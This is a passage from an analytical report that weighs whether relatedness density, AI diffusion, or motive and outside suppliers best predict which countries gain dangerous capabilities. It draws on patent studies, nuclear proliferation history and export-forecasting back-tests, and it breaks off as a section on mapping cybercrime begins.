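| Half of what is missing, for both | 0.77 | 0.33 | 2.4 |
| Half of what is missing in four skills, nothing in the fifth | 0.73 | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| Half for the strong actor, a quarter for the weak one | 0.77 | 0.17 | 4.6 |
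| Three quarters for the strong actor, a tenth for the weak one | 0.88 | 0.11 | 8.2 |

The last two rows cover the case where skilled people get more out of AI, for example by asking better questions and spotting more of its mistakes. If the difference is large enough, AI widens the gap between skilled and unskilled people, and relatedness becomes a better guide than before. The third row covers a skill that AI can't supply, which might be true of some laboratory work. An actor with no chance of having that skill would fail however much AI helped with the other four. The agency would then do better to look for that one skill than to use density, which in effect averages over all five.

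The example has the same structure as the model in *The Theory of Economic Complexity*, where Hidalgo and Stojkoski give each economy a probability of having each capability and each activity a probability of requiring it. Their model extends an older one in which making a product takes several steps and output depends on multiplying the chances of success at each step. Small differences in ability therefore become large differences in output when there are many steps. The model also assumes that capabilities cannot replace one another, which would not hold for an AI model that can stand in for a missing programmer.

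The density score would miss a skill that a group began renting last month, because the skill has not yet affected its country's record of specialisation. It might eventually show up in what the country exports or uploads, but the agency needs to know before then. This problem remains even if, as a defender of the model could fairly argue, AI simply raises every economy's probability of having certain capabilities and the multiplication still holds.

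### What European patents show

The best available test of whether AI weakens the effect of relatedness comes from patents. In *The Interplay Between AI and Technological Relatedness in Shaping Regional Innovation*, D’Alessandro, Santarelli and Vivarelli (2026) studied 302 European regions and 670 patent classes over nine four-year periods from 1986 to 2021. They estimated how the number of patents a region produced in each class depended on its relatedness density for that class and its stock of AI patents in the previous period. They counted two classes as related if the same patents fell into both more often than expected by chance. They left AI patents out of the patent counts they were explaining, so that the same patents wouldn't appear on both sides of the equation.

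Their main model has this form, leaving out the control variables:

$$\text{expected patents} = \exp(0.0240\,D + 0.206\,A - 0.00184\,D A + \dots)$$

Here $D$ is relatedness density on a scale from 0 to 100 and $A$ is the logarithm of the region's AI stock, both measured as differences from their averages. The third term measures how the effect of relatedness changes with the AI stock. In a region with an average AI stock, each extra point of density goes with about 2.4% more patents. In other regions the figure is $0.0240 - 0.00184A$, so it falls as the AI stock rises.

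Raising $A$ by one standard deviation, 1.96, makes the stock roughly seven times as large and reduces the effect of relatedness by $0.00184 \times 1.96 = 0.0036$, or about 15%. The standard error of the third term implies a range of roughly 6% to 25%. A one-standard-deviation increase in density, 16.4 points, is associated with 48% more patents in an average region and 40% more in a region whose AI stock is one standard deviation above average. Even at the largest stock in the data, relatedness keeps about three fifths of its average effect.

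D'Alessandro and colleagues report that the third term was larger after 2005 (−0.00395, compared with −0.00249 before), and take this as a sign that AI's role grew as it matured. But the coefficient on relatedness also rose, from 0.0239 to 0.0338. If AI stocks varied as much in each period as in the full data, a rise of one standard deviation weakened the effect of relatedness by about 20% in the earlier period and 23% in the later one, a small difference. The later result is more reliable because it holds without patents in information and communication technology, while the earlier one does not. For the 5% of patents that later inventors cited most, the weakening is about 25%, so AI may weaken the effect of relatedness slightly more for the most influential inventions.

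These figures only partly support the second argument. The data end in 2021, so they mostly predate the language models that anyone can now question in plain English. They also measure patents by a region's own inventors, which reflect making AI more than obtaining it. A region with many AI patents has many AI engineers, and the engineers, rather than the software, may help it branch out. The researchers do not claim to have shown causation, and they counted patents in a class rather than first entries into it. Nobody has yet published a comparable test for people who only use AI, the case that matters most for the agency.

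### Who actually uses AI

Defenders of the first position reply that if copying were all that mattered, people would use AI about equally everywhere, and they don't. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product, based on adjusted, anonymised data from Microsoft's own products. The figures below are for the second quarter of 2026 and come from coverage of Microsoft's next edition by the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) and by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

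| Place | Share of working-age people using generative AI |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 40.6% |
| United States | 33.0% |
| Japan | 24.7% |
| Thailand | 13.4% |
| Global North | 28.8% |
| World | 18.8% |
| Global South | 16.2% |

The gap between North and South also grew, from 12.1 percentage points in the first quarter to 12.6 in the second, although the North's rate was about 1.8 times the South's in both. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* attributes the gap to weak electricity supply and internet connections, along with shortages of data, skills and good management.

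The reply is right that access alone doesn't make people users, but it is less clear that related skills do. The United States ranks 21st in the world for AI use, despite its many AI developers. Anthropic again found in January 2026 that income per person explains most of the differences between countries in the use of its Claude models. Within the United States, however, the mix of occupations was a key factor, including how many people in a state work with computers. Skills may matter more once income and infrastructure are broadly similar, which would fit the GitHub result that density works better for comparing one country's options than for comparing countries.

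National usage rates are also a poor guide to where most users live. The averages for the North, the South and the world imply that about a fifth of working-age people live in the North, so roughly two thirds of all users live in the South. Thailand's 13.4% amounts to several million people. Most of them presumably use AI for study, work or entertainment, but a low national rate would not prevent a small group from using it to do harm.

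## The case that motive, money and outside help matter more than related skills

Most countries able to build a dangerous weapon never try, so an agency could measure every country's skills perfectly and still watch the wrong ones. Supporters of the third position draw on research into the spread of weapons. They argue that threats, rivals and alliances decide who tries, and that a determined country with money or a foreign supplier can succeed even if it starts with few related skills.

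Nuclear weapons are the best test of this claim because researchers have recorded both what countries could do and what they did. *Examination of Deep Learning Algorithm for Nuclear Proliferation Risk Modeling* (Kim, Yim and colleagues, 2023) uses a count in which 31 countries have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 have pursued one and 10 have acquired a weapon.

### Able countries that held back

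Latency is having the technical ability to build a weapon without having decided to build one. One way to measure it is to look for plants that can make a bomb's fuel, either by producing highly enriched uranium or by extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. The political scientist Nicholas Miller reports in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that 21 countries have developed such plants without acquiring nuclear weapons.

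Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke instead counted how many of seven ingredients a country has, including uranium deposits, metallurgists, explosives specialists and the capacity to make nitric acid. As with relatedness density, a country counts as closer to a weapon the more of the surrounding abilities it has. The score also shares density's weakness, because a country that lacks only one ingredient scores six out of seven even if that ingredient is indispensable.

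*Nuclear Weapons Latency* describes a simulation that estimates how long a country would need to build a deliverable weapon, given the possible routes and the time each step takes. For South Korea, building either of two kinds of reprocessing plant would shorten that time, and building a commercial enrichment plant would shorten it even more. The simulation assumes that the country has already decided to build a weapon, so it can't help predict whether a country will build one.

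Some countries deliberately stop at latency, the ability to build a bomb without having one. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* lists Argentina, Germany, Iran, Spain and Taiwan among the other countries that have used their bomb-making potential to deter threats or gain influence. For a country with this strategy, growing ability may not be a step towards a weapon.

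### Why nuclear energy rarely led to weapons

A nuclear energy programme trains nuclear engineers, produces plutonium and gives a country an innocent reason to buy sensitive equipment. If related skills decided who acquires a weapon, countries with power reactors should have been much more likely to seek one. Miller tested this using one observation per country per year from 1954 to 2000.

His figures imply only 15 new weapons programmes in about 6,200 observations, a base rate of roughly 0.24% a year. One of the 15 began in a country with a working power reactor. Counting reactors still under construction raises that number to four.

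| | Reactor working or under construction | No such reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes that succeeded | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US assessments that underestimated the weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| US assessments that overestimated it | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Years of seeking a weapon in which the US imposed sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

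The first row seems to favour related skills, but it depends on only four cases, including Iran, whose energy programme was dormant when its weapons programme began. Miller then ran nine statistical models, using three measures of nuclear energy and three sets of controls. Seven gave a negative effect, and none gave an effect distinguishable from zero. With so few cases, he could have missed a moderate effect, but probably not a large one.

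He explains the result by two political effects that offset the technical advantage. The first is a higher risk of detection, because reactors are visible, their owners buy from foreign firms, and inspectors usually visit them. The second is vulnerability to sanctions, because 31 countries run nuclear energy programmes but only 12 make fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. In 1977, when the United States pressed Taiwan over its nuclear work, most Taiwanese officials at one meeting favoured giving way. They expected reactors to supply half of the island's electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel.

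The evidence on detection comes from 60 declassified American assessments of 15 countries, and these assessments may not be typical of those still secret. The analysts were right about equally often for countries with reactors (37% of the time) and countries without them (33%). But they tended to overrate countries with reactors, whose related skills were visible, and to miss progress in the others. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and judged that Iraq would need a foreign reactor to build a bomb by the 1990s. Iraq pursued uranium enrichment instead, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort.

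### Weak starters and their suppliers

Japan has had a large nuclear energy programme since the 1960s and has extracted plutonium from used fuel, but it has never actively pursued a weapon. Miller lists American protection, public opposition, international norms and the interests of the nuclear industry among the reasons. After North Korea's 2006 test, Japanese industry officials opposed even considering a weapon because it might disrupt their reprocessing plans. Miller also argues that Germany would probably have acquired nuclear weapons if timely intelligence and American pressure had not stopped it.

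Pakistan and North Korea both have nuclear weapons, although a ranking by civilian industry would have put them well below Japan and Germany, which have none. The Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan stole plans for uranium-enrichment centrifuges from a European fuel company, and China gave Pakistan enough highly enriched uranium for a few bombs in the early 1980s. North Korea secretly built a reactor, and by 1992 international inspectors thought it had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two weapons.

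Foreign help was sometimes less useful than it looks. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025), political scientist Alexander Montgomery explains that Khan stole a design the European company had already abandoned, and that the plans were incomplete and lacked the designers' tacit knowledge. He cites an estimate that Pakistan needed six years to complete its centrifuge, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simpler ones themselves. The *Nuclear Weapons Latency* simulation likewise suggests that Khan changed Pakistan's route to a bomb but may have had little effect on the timing.

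Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Because his customers used the same parts, intelligence agencies learned what to look for. They had followed the network for years before they intercepted a shipment to Libya in 2003. Khan said that Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure and trained people they needed. North Korea chose a better design and made the parts at home, but its first test used plutonium, so Khan's help did not speed up that test.

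These cases only partly support the third position. They show that a country can succeed from a poor starting position, and that a supplier can provide a route that the country's own industry could not. But they also show that the buyer's skills affect what it can do with its purchase. Montgomery goes further, arguing that the spread of centrifuges slowed proliferation overall. That is harder to establish, because nobody knows what Iran or Libya would have achieved without Khan.

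### Can statistics predict who will try?

If motive matters most, data about threats and relationships should predict nuclear programmes better than data about skills. In *Predicting Proliferation* (2016), Kaplow and Gartzke looked for the conditions under which countries with latent ability launch a full weapons effort, and judged theories by how well each predicted cases not used to fit the model. Kim and colleagues report that the strongest predictor was having a rival with nuclear weapons.

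Goldblum, Reddie and colleagues (2019), in *The Nuclear Network*, used only relationships between countries. They combined conflicts, alliances, trade and nuclear cooperation agreements from 1951 to 1990 into one score, weighting each kind of link by how well it had matched known nuclear activity the year before. Nuclear cooperation was generally the best indicator, followed by conflict, while more trade went with slightly less nuclear activity.

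Countries with no nuclear activity had an average rank of 0.45, on a scale where 1 is the highest-scoring country of the year. Those exploring a weapon averaged 0.65, those pursuing one 0.86, and those that had one 0.93. The groups still overlap a lot. An inactive country one standard deviation above its group's average would rank 0.72, above the average explorer, and the data contain 22 times as many inactive cases as explorers. The score also identifies existing programmes better than it predicts new ones, because a country's status seldom changes from one year to the next.

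Kim and colleagues trained a neural network on 41 variables covering 119 countries up to 2000, and it sorted countries into four groups (no interest, exploring, pursuing and acquiring) with over 90% accuracy. But a model can score nearly that high without detecting any programmes. In Goldblum and colleagues' data, 88% of observations involved no nuclear activity, so always predicting "no interest" would be right 88% of the time.

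The test was also easy, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They split the observations at random, so the model could be trained on North Korea in 1981 and 1983 and then tested on North Korea in 1982. In a harder test, they left all the data on one country out of the training and then tested the model on that country. For North Korea, the model's results roughly matched the period of active pursuit but missed the early exploration in the 1960s and 1970s, when a warning would have been most useful. For Iran, the result depended on which historians' dates they used.

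Coles, Dalton and colleagues (2011) compared skills and motives directly in *Utility of Social Modeling in Assessment of a State's Propensity*. They built a model that gives each country a probability for each of five levels of risk. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to about 1.4 (the worst possible), the average distance between these probabilities and the historical record was 0.83 with technical factors alone, 0.86 with political and social factors alone, and 0.73 with both.

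The comparison suggests that ability and motive each add information, but the errors are very large. If the mix of cases was like that in Goldblum and colleagues' data, a forecast of "not interested" for every country in every year would have scored about 0.14. That forecast would be useless to the agency, so an average score reveals little when nearly all the cases are negative.

Trade data, which are used to build the product space, may help too. *Integrating Econometrics and Artificial Intelligence to Assess the Impact of Trade* (Lee, Lim and Yim, 2026) found that records of particular goods improved predictions of nuclear risk. The most informative category was signalling explosives, and others included pumps, plastic pipes and steel bars. Most of these have many ordinary uses. Because there have been so few nuclear programmes, a model can easily pick out goods that the countries with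 programmes happened to trade for unrelated reasons.

Human analysts had some success in judging motives directly. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examined nearly 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966. Close to 80% of those that could be tested were correct. The analysts went from highly inaccurate in the late 1950s to highly accurate in the 1960s, apparently because they learned from their early failures. An agency new to forecasting AI misuse should perhaps expect its early forecasts to be poor too.

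### Money, organisation and armed drones

A country that decides to acquire a weapon still has to pay for it and reorganise its forces to use it. These two demands are the basis of Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, published in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). Aircraft carriers require a great deal of money and organisational change, so few navies operate them. Suicide bombing is cheap, but many long-established militant groups did not adopt it because it clashed with how they already recruited and fought. Newer groups could adopt it more easily because they had fewer habits to change.

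Experience with similar work raises an organisation's relatedness density score, but it can also leave the organisation with routines that make a new method harder to adopt. If AI makes attacks cheap but requires new ways of working, a young criminal group might adopt it sooner than an established military unit with more skilled staff.

A new supplier can change which countries acquire a weapon, as happened with armed drones. *Who's Prone to Drone?* (2022), by Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann, examines which countries sought and obtained them between 1994 and 2019. It finds that autocracies became more likely than democracies to acquire armed drones only after China entered the export market in 2011. A forecast based on each country's own aircraft industry would have missed this change, because the buyers did not need to make the drones.

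Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages. New users first gain access to it, then put it into wide use, then change their systems to fit it, and finally other countries try to contain or reverse the spread, for example through arms control or stronger norms. Failure at any stage can limit the technology's effect, and export controls, monitoring or sabotage can delay access. He expects AI to follow the same pattern, since it could help a country design centrifuge parts quickly but could also help inspectors find the factory. Digital files are easy to share, but investigators who find them can use them as evidence of what the owner intended.

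He concludes from this that new technologies will probably have only a small net effect on nuclear proliferation. His argument is strongest where the later stages are slow and visible, as they are for a nuclear weapon. It would be less reassuring for an attack that an actor could prepare and carry out before anyone could respond.

### What relatedness may still contribute

Those who think relatedness predicts acquisition can accept most of this history. They reply that motive explains which capable countries pursue a weapon, so relatedness may still determine which countries are capable and how fast they can move. Miller's results partly support them. In the model where nuclear energy raised the odds of seeking a weapon by a statistically uncertain 40%, a basic level of industrial capacity multiplied those odds by about seven. Miller measured that capacity from steel and electricity, so the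 result is stronger evidence for the importance of broad industrial ability than for that of closeness to nuclear technology.

Related skills may matter more once a country has decided to try. Kim and colleagues describe earlier research comparing Iran and Pakistan, which found that dense networks of nuclear researchers help a programme succeed. Montgomery also lists tacit knowledge and a suitable industrial base among the conditions for adopting a technology, and these are much the same things that density is meant to measure.

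A hypothetical example shows how skills and motive could together narrow the list of likely weapon builders. Suppose that 2 of 200 countries will try to build a weapon, that 40 countries have the necessary skills, and that 8 of those 40 face a serious threat. If both are among the 8, then 1% of all countries, 5% of the skilled ones, and 25% of the skilled and threatened ones will try. Each filter makes the share five times as large. But if one of the two is an unskilled country with a generous supplier, even the list of 40 misses it.

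Motive can also create the related skills. France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan began building power reactors only after they had started their weapons programmes. Sweden designed its early nuclear energy programme partly to prepare for a weapon, then gave up the weapon plan, in part because it came to depend on American technology. A sudden rise in density might therefore be a sign of intent, but that intent may not last, as in Sweden.

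### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, but software needs no comparable material. An enrichment plant gives off heat that satellites can detect, and its builders have to order unusual parts and metals, whereas someone can write attack software in an ordinary office on ordinary computers. Both restraints Miller describes are therefore weaker for software, because there is much less to detect and a supplier cannot take back a downloaded model the way it can cut off reactor fuel.

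If many more actors have the necessary ability, skills narrow the list less and motive should matter more. But if trying is cheap and hard to detect, even a weak motive may be enough, so far more actors will probably try. The nuclear base rate of 0.24% a year would then be much too low for cyberattacks. Outside help is also easier to arrange, since governments already buy spyware they could not write themselves. But North Korea shows that a poor country can also train its own hackers.

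Biological weapons are closer to the nuclear case, because an attacker needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill as well as a design. But the equipment is smaller and more common than an enrichment plant, and much of it has everyday medical uses. The agency could expect a biological weapons programme to leave some physical evidence, but less than a nuclear one.

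## How well relatedness forecasts new entrants

The three positions differ first on whether relatedness can predict new entrants. If existing skills decide who acquires a capability, ranking countries by density should predict new entrants better than ranking them by something simpler, such as income. If copying, motive or outside help matters more, density should add little. Most of the evidence comes from trade, which favours the measure because economists designed it for trade data and countries gain thousands of new export specialisations every year.

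### Significant results and useful forecasts

Most studies of relatedness report a statistically significant effect, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a result as strong. But a significant effect can still predict entry poorly, because with hundreds of thousands of observations, even a tiny difference between entrants and non-entrants is significant.

Nomaler and Verspagen (2022), in *Some New Views on Product Space and Related Diversification*, tested density and eleven similar measures on the exports of 155 countries in 5,197 products between 2012 and 2018. They asked whether each measure was higher for the specialisations countries gained than for those they could have gained but didn't, and ran matching tests for losses. Each of the 504 tests on the full data gave a result that chance would produce less than once in 10,000 tries (p < 0.0001).

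They then took one product at a time, as the agency would with a dangerous capability, and tested whether the measures could predict which countries would gain it. The predictions were significant at the 1% level for at most 30% of products. It was easier to predict which products a given country would gain, which matches the GitHub result for software. Sample size explains part of the gap, since a test on one product covers only 155 countries, but the agency would have no more countries than that either.

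A second study, *Related or Unrelated Diversification* (Nomaler and Verspagen, 2023), tested how often density correctly identified new specialisations, using a coarser list of 1,224 products. Between 2012 and 2018, countries gained a specialisation in 6,297 of 165,775 possible cases, a base rate of 3.8%. Among the 3.8% of cases with the highest density, 10.2% were real gains. That is 2.7 times the base rate, but about nine in ten of these predictions were wrong, even though density was highly statistically significant in the same data.

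De Wettinck and colleagues say density indicates how likely a country is to gain a specialisation. Density can rank cases by that likelihood, but a density of 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance of gaining the specialisation.

### How to score a forecast

Suppose the agency flags 20 countries, 5 of them acquire the capability, and 10 countries acquire it in all. Precision is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be real, here 5/20, or 25%. Recall is the share of real cases that the agency flagged, here 5/10, or 50%. The F1 score combines them:

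$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 0.5}{0.25 + 0.5} = 0.33$$

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a forecaster can't score well by flagging every country or by flagging only one that is almost certain to enter.

Most methods give each case a score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose a cutoff for flagging cases. Best F1 is the highest F1 that any cutoff gives. Precision in the top 1,000 avoids that choice by measuring the share of predictions that came true among the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs of country and product. Both measures are global because they compare all countries at once. A country-level measure is calculated from each country's top ten products and then averaged over countries.

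### Density against simple rules

Tacchella, Zaccaria and colleagues (2021), in *Relatedness in the Era of Machine Learning*, used these scores to compare the product space with much simpler rules. They tried to predict each country's exports five years ahead, using data on 169 countries' exports of about 5,000 products from 2007 to 2018.

The researchers set aside 13 countries and calculated proximities from the other 156. For each of the 13, they calculated the density of every product with a specialisation ratio (RCA) below 0.25 and checked whether the ratio had reached 1 five years later. They repeated this with a different 13 until every country had been set aside once. The limit of 0.25 excludes countries that hover around the threshold of 1 and cross it by chance. Setting countries aside prevents a model from identifying a country by its exports and basing its predictions on what that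 country did in other years.

One simple rule ranked products by their current export level, so a product with a ratio of 0.2 came ahead of one with 0.05. Another kept the density formula but replaced the real proximities with random numbers.

On the global scores, the product space did only slightly better than the random network, and worse than even a network that linked products by the wording of their customs descriptions. The present export level also did better, with more than twice the product space's precision in the top 1,000. On the country-level score, the product space clearly beat the random network but did no better than the present export level. Its links therefore contain information, but mostly about which product a country will add next.

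The best forecasts came from decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about what a country exports, where each answer determines the next question. The researchers used boosted trees, a method that builds many trees in sequence, with each new tree correcting the errors of those before it. The trees raised best F1 by 96% over the product space and precision in the top 1,000 by 350%. (A rise of 350% would make it 4.5 times as high, but the paper's conclusion says "up to 3.5 times better", so the exact gain is unclear.)

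Decision trees can learn that one product helps only if another is also present, or that exporting something makes entry less likely. Density can't represent either pattern because it adds up a country's related products one by one. *Product Progression* (Albora, Pietronero and colleagues, 2021) shows a tree for certain electronic valves and tubes. The tree first splits on whether the country exports chromium, which manufacturers use in cathode-ray tubes to reduce X-ray leaks. A later split, on goat hides, looks like a coincidence.

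In Tacchella and colleagues' test, the data for the other 156 countries ran to the end of the period, so a model could learn which industries were spreading during the years it was predicting. This made the test not quite a forecast. Albora and colleagues avoided this overlap by training on data up to 2013 and predicting 2018. They counted a product as new only if the country's ratio had stayed below 0.25 in every year from 1996 to 2013. By this rule there were 2,561 entries in about 412,000 possible cases, a base rate of 0.6%.

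| Method | Cases flagged | Real entries among them | Precision | Recall | Best F1 | Correct out of ten picks per country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 6,925 | 203 | 2.9% | 7.9% | 0.043 | 0.58 |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 8,292 | 213 | 2.6% | 8.3% | 0.039 | 0.53 |
| Present export level | 11,676 | 263 | 2.3% | 10.3% | 0.037 | 0.39 |
| Flag everything | 411,991 | 2,561 | 0.6% | 100% | 0.012 | – |

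The boosted trees were almost five times as precise as flagging everything, yet about 97 of every 100 flags were wrong. A method can therefore improve on the product space by a large percentage and still forecast poorly. Overall accuracy doesn't help judge these methods, because the boosted trees scored 97.8% and predicting no entries at all would have scored 99.4%.

Trees may also be hard to use for dangerous capabilities. The researchers trained a separate model for each product, using the countries that had come to export it. If only five or six countries have a capability, a tree has very few examples to learn from. *Machine learning to assess relatedness* (2022) extends the comparison to individual firms, which do the exporting.

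### Why the product space did poorly

Tacchella and colleagues attribute much of the failure to a lack of data. About 5,000 products form some 12.5 million pairs, and the product space uses data from about 170 countries to estimate the strength of the link between each pair, so many links are bound to be coincidences. The researchers say a good estimate would need tens or hundreds of thousands of observations.

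To support this diagnosis, they used the trees' predictions to build a new map of products, then applied the ordinary density formula to it. Precision in the top 1,000 was 259% higher than with the product space. Since the formula was the same, poor proximities must have caused much of the product space's lower precision. This should be less of a problem in data with fewer categories. The GitHub study, for example, has 163 countries from which to estimate proximities for only 1,711 pairs of software bundles, because it has 59 bundles.

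The other problem is that diversified economies score highly for almost every product. In their 2023 study, Nomaler and Verspagen found that the number of products a country specialises in explains about 92% of the variation in density. Adding the number of countries that specialise in each product brings this to 93%. Neither count measures which products are related, so only about 7% of the variation is left for relatedness.

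A random network could do almost as well as the real one because, even with meaningless links, density is higher for countries that make many products, and those countries are more likely to add new ones.

### Correcting for diversification

Relative density is meant to correct this fault. It takes a country's density for an activity, subtracts the country's average density over the activities it lacks, and divides by the standard deviation of those densities. Suppose a diversified country has a density of 0.52 for security tools, an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Its relative density is 0.4. A narrow economy with a density of 0.18, an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.04 has a relative density of 2, so it ranks above the diversified country despite its lower ordinary density.

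The narrow economy may not be the likelier entrant, though. Tacchella and colleagues tried the same correction and found that it made the scores worse about 45% of the time, because diversification is itself a useful predictor.

Keeping diversification and relatedness as separate predictors may work better. When Nomaler and Verspagen did this, the share of correct picks rose from 10.2% to 13.6%. But they fitted the weights to the same entries they were predicting, so the gain would probably be smaller in a real forecast.

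Researchers also disagree about where relatedness matters most. Pinheiro, Hartmann and colleagues (2021), in *The time and frequency of unrelated diversification*, found that it matters more in simple economies. They estimated that new products have an average relative density of 1.5 in a country scoring −1 on an index of economic complexity, compared with 0.7 in a country scoring +1. Nomaler and Verspagen, by contrast, found that relatedness matters mainly in countries that are already diversified.

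A likely reason is that relative density still reflects how common a product is. Common products tend to have high density in every country, and less diversified countries mostly add common products. Pinheiro and colleagues would count such an addition as related, while Nomaler and Verspagen attribute it to the product being common. Nomaler and Verspagen's approach suits the agency better because dangerous capabilities are rare.

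### The case for the defence

A defender of relatedness can reply that these tests mostly count against one way of measuring it. Li and Neffke (2022), in *Evaluating the principle of relatedness*, tested 32,480 ways of measuring it, using employment data from 415 industries in 927 American cities. They fitted each version to part of the data and used it to predict the rest, repeating this 100 times. 88% of the versions beat a typical random network at predicting the size of a local industry, and 78% did so at predicting its growth.

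The 2007 density formula ranked near the middle for predicting growth when its links were estimated from country data, but in the top 8% when they were estimated from city data. This fits Tacchella and colleagues' diagnosis, since there are many more cities than countries. Li and Neffke also found that the size of related industries predicted employment, while the number of them added little or nothing. An agency might therefore do better to count programmers than software specialisations.

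Even so, relatedness was much better at explaining where industries already were than where they would grow. The model explained 6.0% of the variation in growth without a density term, and the best version explained 7.6%. Li and Neffke also looked at sudden growth, which they defined as an industry's specialisation ratio rising from below 0.25 in 2011 to above 1 in 2019. This happened in 3.36% of the cases with the most room for growth according to the method, compared with 2.68% on average.

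The method was better at ruling industries out, since those already much larger than expected seldom grew suddenly. It ranked some implausible cases among the most promising, such as deep-sea shipping in landlocked Phoenix and gold mining in Pittsburgh, which has no gold. Li and Neffke suggest using relatedness to find such anomalies and then asking what the place lacks. A country with high density but no dangerous capability might lack a motive.

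Fessina, Albora and colleagues (2022), in *Which products activate a product?*, tested whether relatedness adds to the present export level, which had beaten density as a predictor. They measured relatedness with a product map they had built using a random forest. Best F1 rose from 0.035 with the present export level alone to 0.039 with both, so relatedness added some predictive information. The coefficients were significant at the 99.9% level, but the combined model's pseudo-R², a measure of fit that is 0 for a model with no predictors, was only 0.027.

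Relatedness also had some value in predicting the topics in which participants in decisions about Antarctica specialise. *Attention shapes collective decisions for the Antarctic global commons* (2026) built its network from earlier records only and compared each new specialisation with alternatives weighted by their past popularity. The new specialisation was closer to the participant's existing ones 62.5% of the time, where 50% would suggest no effect.

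Cristina Pinheiro (2025) argues in *Relatedness and economic complexity as tools for industrial policy* that the literature may overestimate the effect of relatedness and overlook government policy's role in past diversification. This objection supports the third position. If a government deliberately built two neighbouring industries, the data would show a move into a related industry, but the government's motive would explain much of that move.

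### The nearest test for AI

In their study of 103 AI-enabling goods, Moon and colleagues gave each economy a score for potential, based on the goods in which it did not yet specialise:

$$G_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{p}\omega_{cp}\,q_p$$

The sum runs over those goods, $N_c$ is the number of them, $\omega_{cp}$ is the economy's density for each good, and $q_p$ is the good's complexity on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers compared each economy's potential in 2007–2011 with how its exports had changed by 2019–2023. They had usable data for 141 economies and adjusted for income per person, overall complexity and starting level.

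Economies with 0.1 higher potential increased the share of AI-enabling goods in their exports by about 1.6 percentage points more (p = 0.011). They also gained about 1.6 more specialisations in these goods, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.13). The standard error implies a range from 0.5 fewer to 3.8 more specialisations, so the data are compatible with either a useful effect or none.

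The export share is a poor measure of entry because it can rise when a country sells more of what it already makes. The number of specialisations is closer to what the agency needs, but it is net of losses and does not show whether countries entered the goods for which they scored highest.

The researchers tested the model in-sample, fitting it to all the data without trying to predict new cases. Their results include some candidates that someone could check later. Among the goods each country did not yet specialise in, semiconductor inspection instruments scored highest for South Korea and memory chips for Vietnam.

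Many of the goods also have uses outside AI, and the study omits software and computing power, which matter more for most kinds of misuse. None of the studies described here tests whether relatedness predicts who will gain attack software or the ability to design biological agents.

### A back-test for dangerous capabilities

The agency could run such a back-test itself by applying a forecasting method to a past date, using only what was known then, and checking the forecast against what happened next.

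The agency would first choose a cutoff date, such as the end of 2021, and use only data available by then. The cutoff has to apply to the network and the categories as well as each country's record, which rules out groupings built later, like the GitHub study's software bundles.

Next, the agency would define entry before looking at the outcomes. For attack software, entry might mean the first documented use of a tool that people in the country wrote. Buying a tool would need a separate test, because skills may be better at predicting who writes a tool than who buys one. The evidence of entry should come from outside the data used to calculate density. Otherwise, publishing more code could both raise a country's density and make it appear to have entered.

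The agency would then rank every country that lacked the capability at the end of 2021, first by density and then by each simple alternative:

- **Income per person**, which predicts a lot about who uses AI.
- **Population**, because a larger country has more chances of producing one competent team.
- **Present skill level**, such as the number of working security researchers, because the equivalent rule in trade beat the product space.
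- **Number of specialisations**, to check that density is not just measuring diversification.

Density would be worth using only if it beat these rankings, or improved the best of them when the agency combined the two.

A single test would rarely show whether density forecasts new entrants better than income does. Suppose 150 countries lack a capability, the agency lists the top 10 by each method, and 6 of the 150 gain the capability within three years. Density's list includes 3 of the 6 entrants and income's includes 2, so their precision is 30% and 20%. A random list would include 3 or more only about once in 250 tries, so density has clearly beaten chance. But its lead over income is one country, which could easily be luck. The agency would need to repeat the test for many dates and capabilities to learn which method forecasts better.

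Secrecy would make the results harder to interpret. If a country was forecast to gain a capability and secretly did so in 2022, the forecast would count as a false alarm until someone found out. The agency should therefore wait before scoring recent years, and rescore old forecasts when new evidence appears.

Repeated tests could also help decide between the three positions. If software and data now spread without related skills, density's advantage over income as a predictor should shrink as free AI models improve. If motive matters most, adding information about a country's rivals and suppliers should improve the ranking more than adding density.

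## Who gains the ability to attack computer systems

Attack software is written in the same languages as other software, by people with many of the same skills. If relatedness can predict any dangerous capability, it should predict this one. To check, the agency needs a record of where attackers live, which is hard to get because they route their traffic through other people's computers, often abroad. In *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index*, Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues (2024) instead asked people who track attackers where the attackers are based.

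### The World Cybercrime Index

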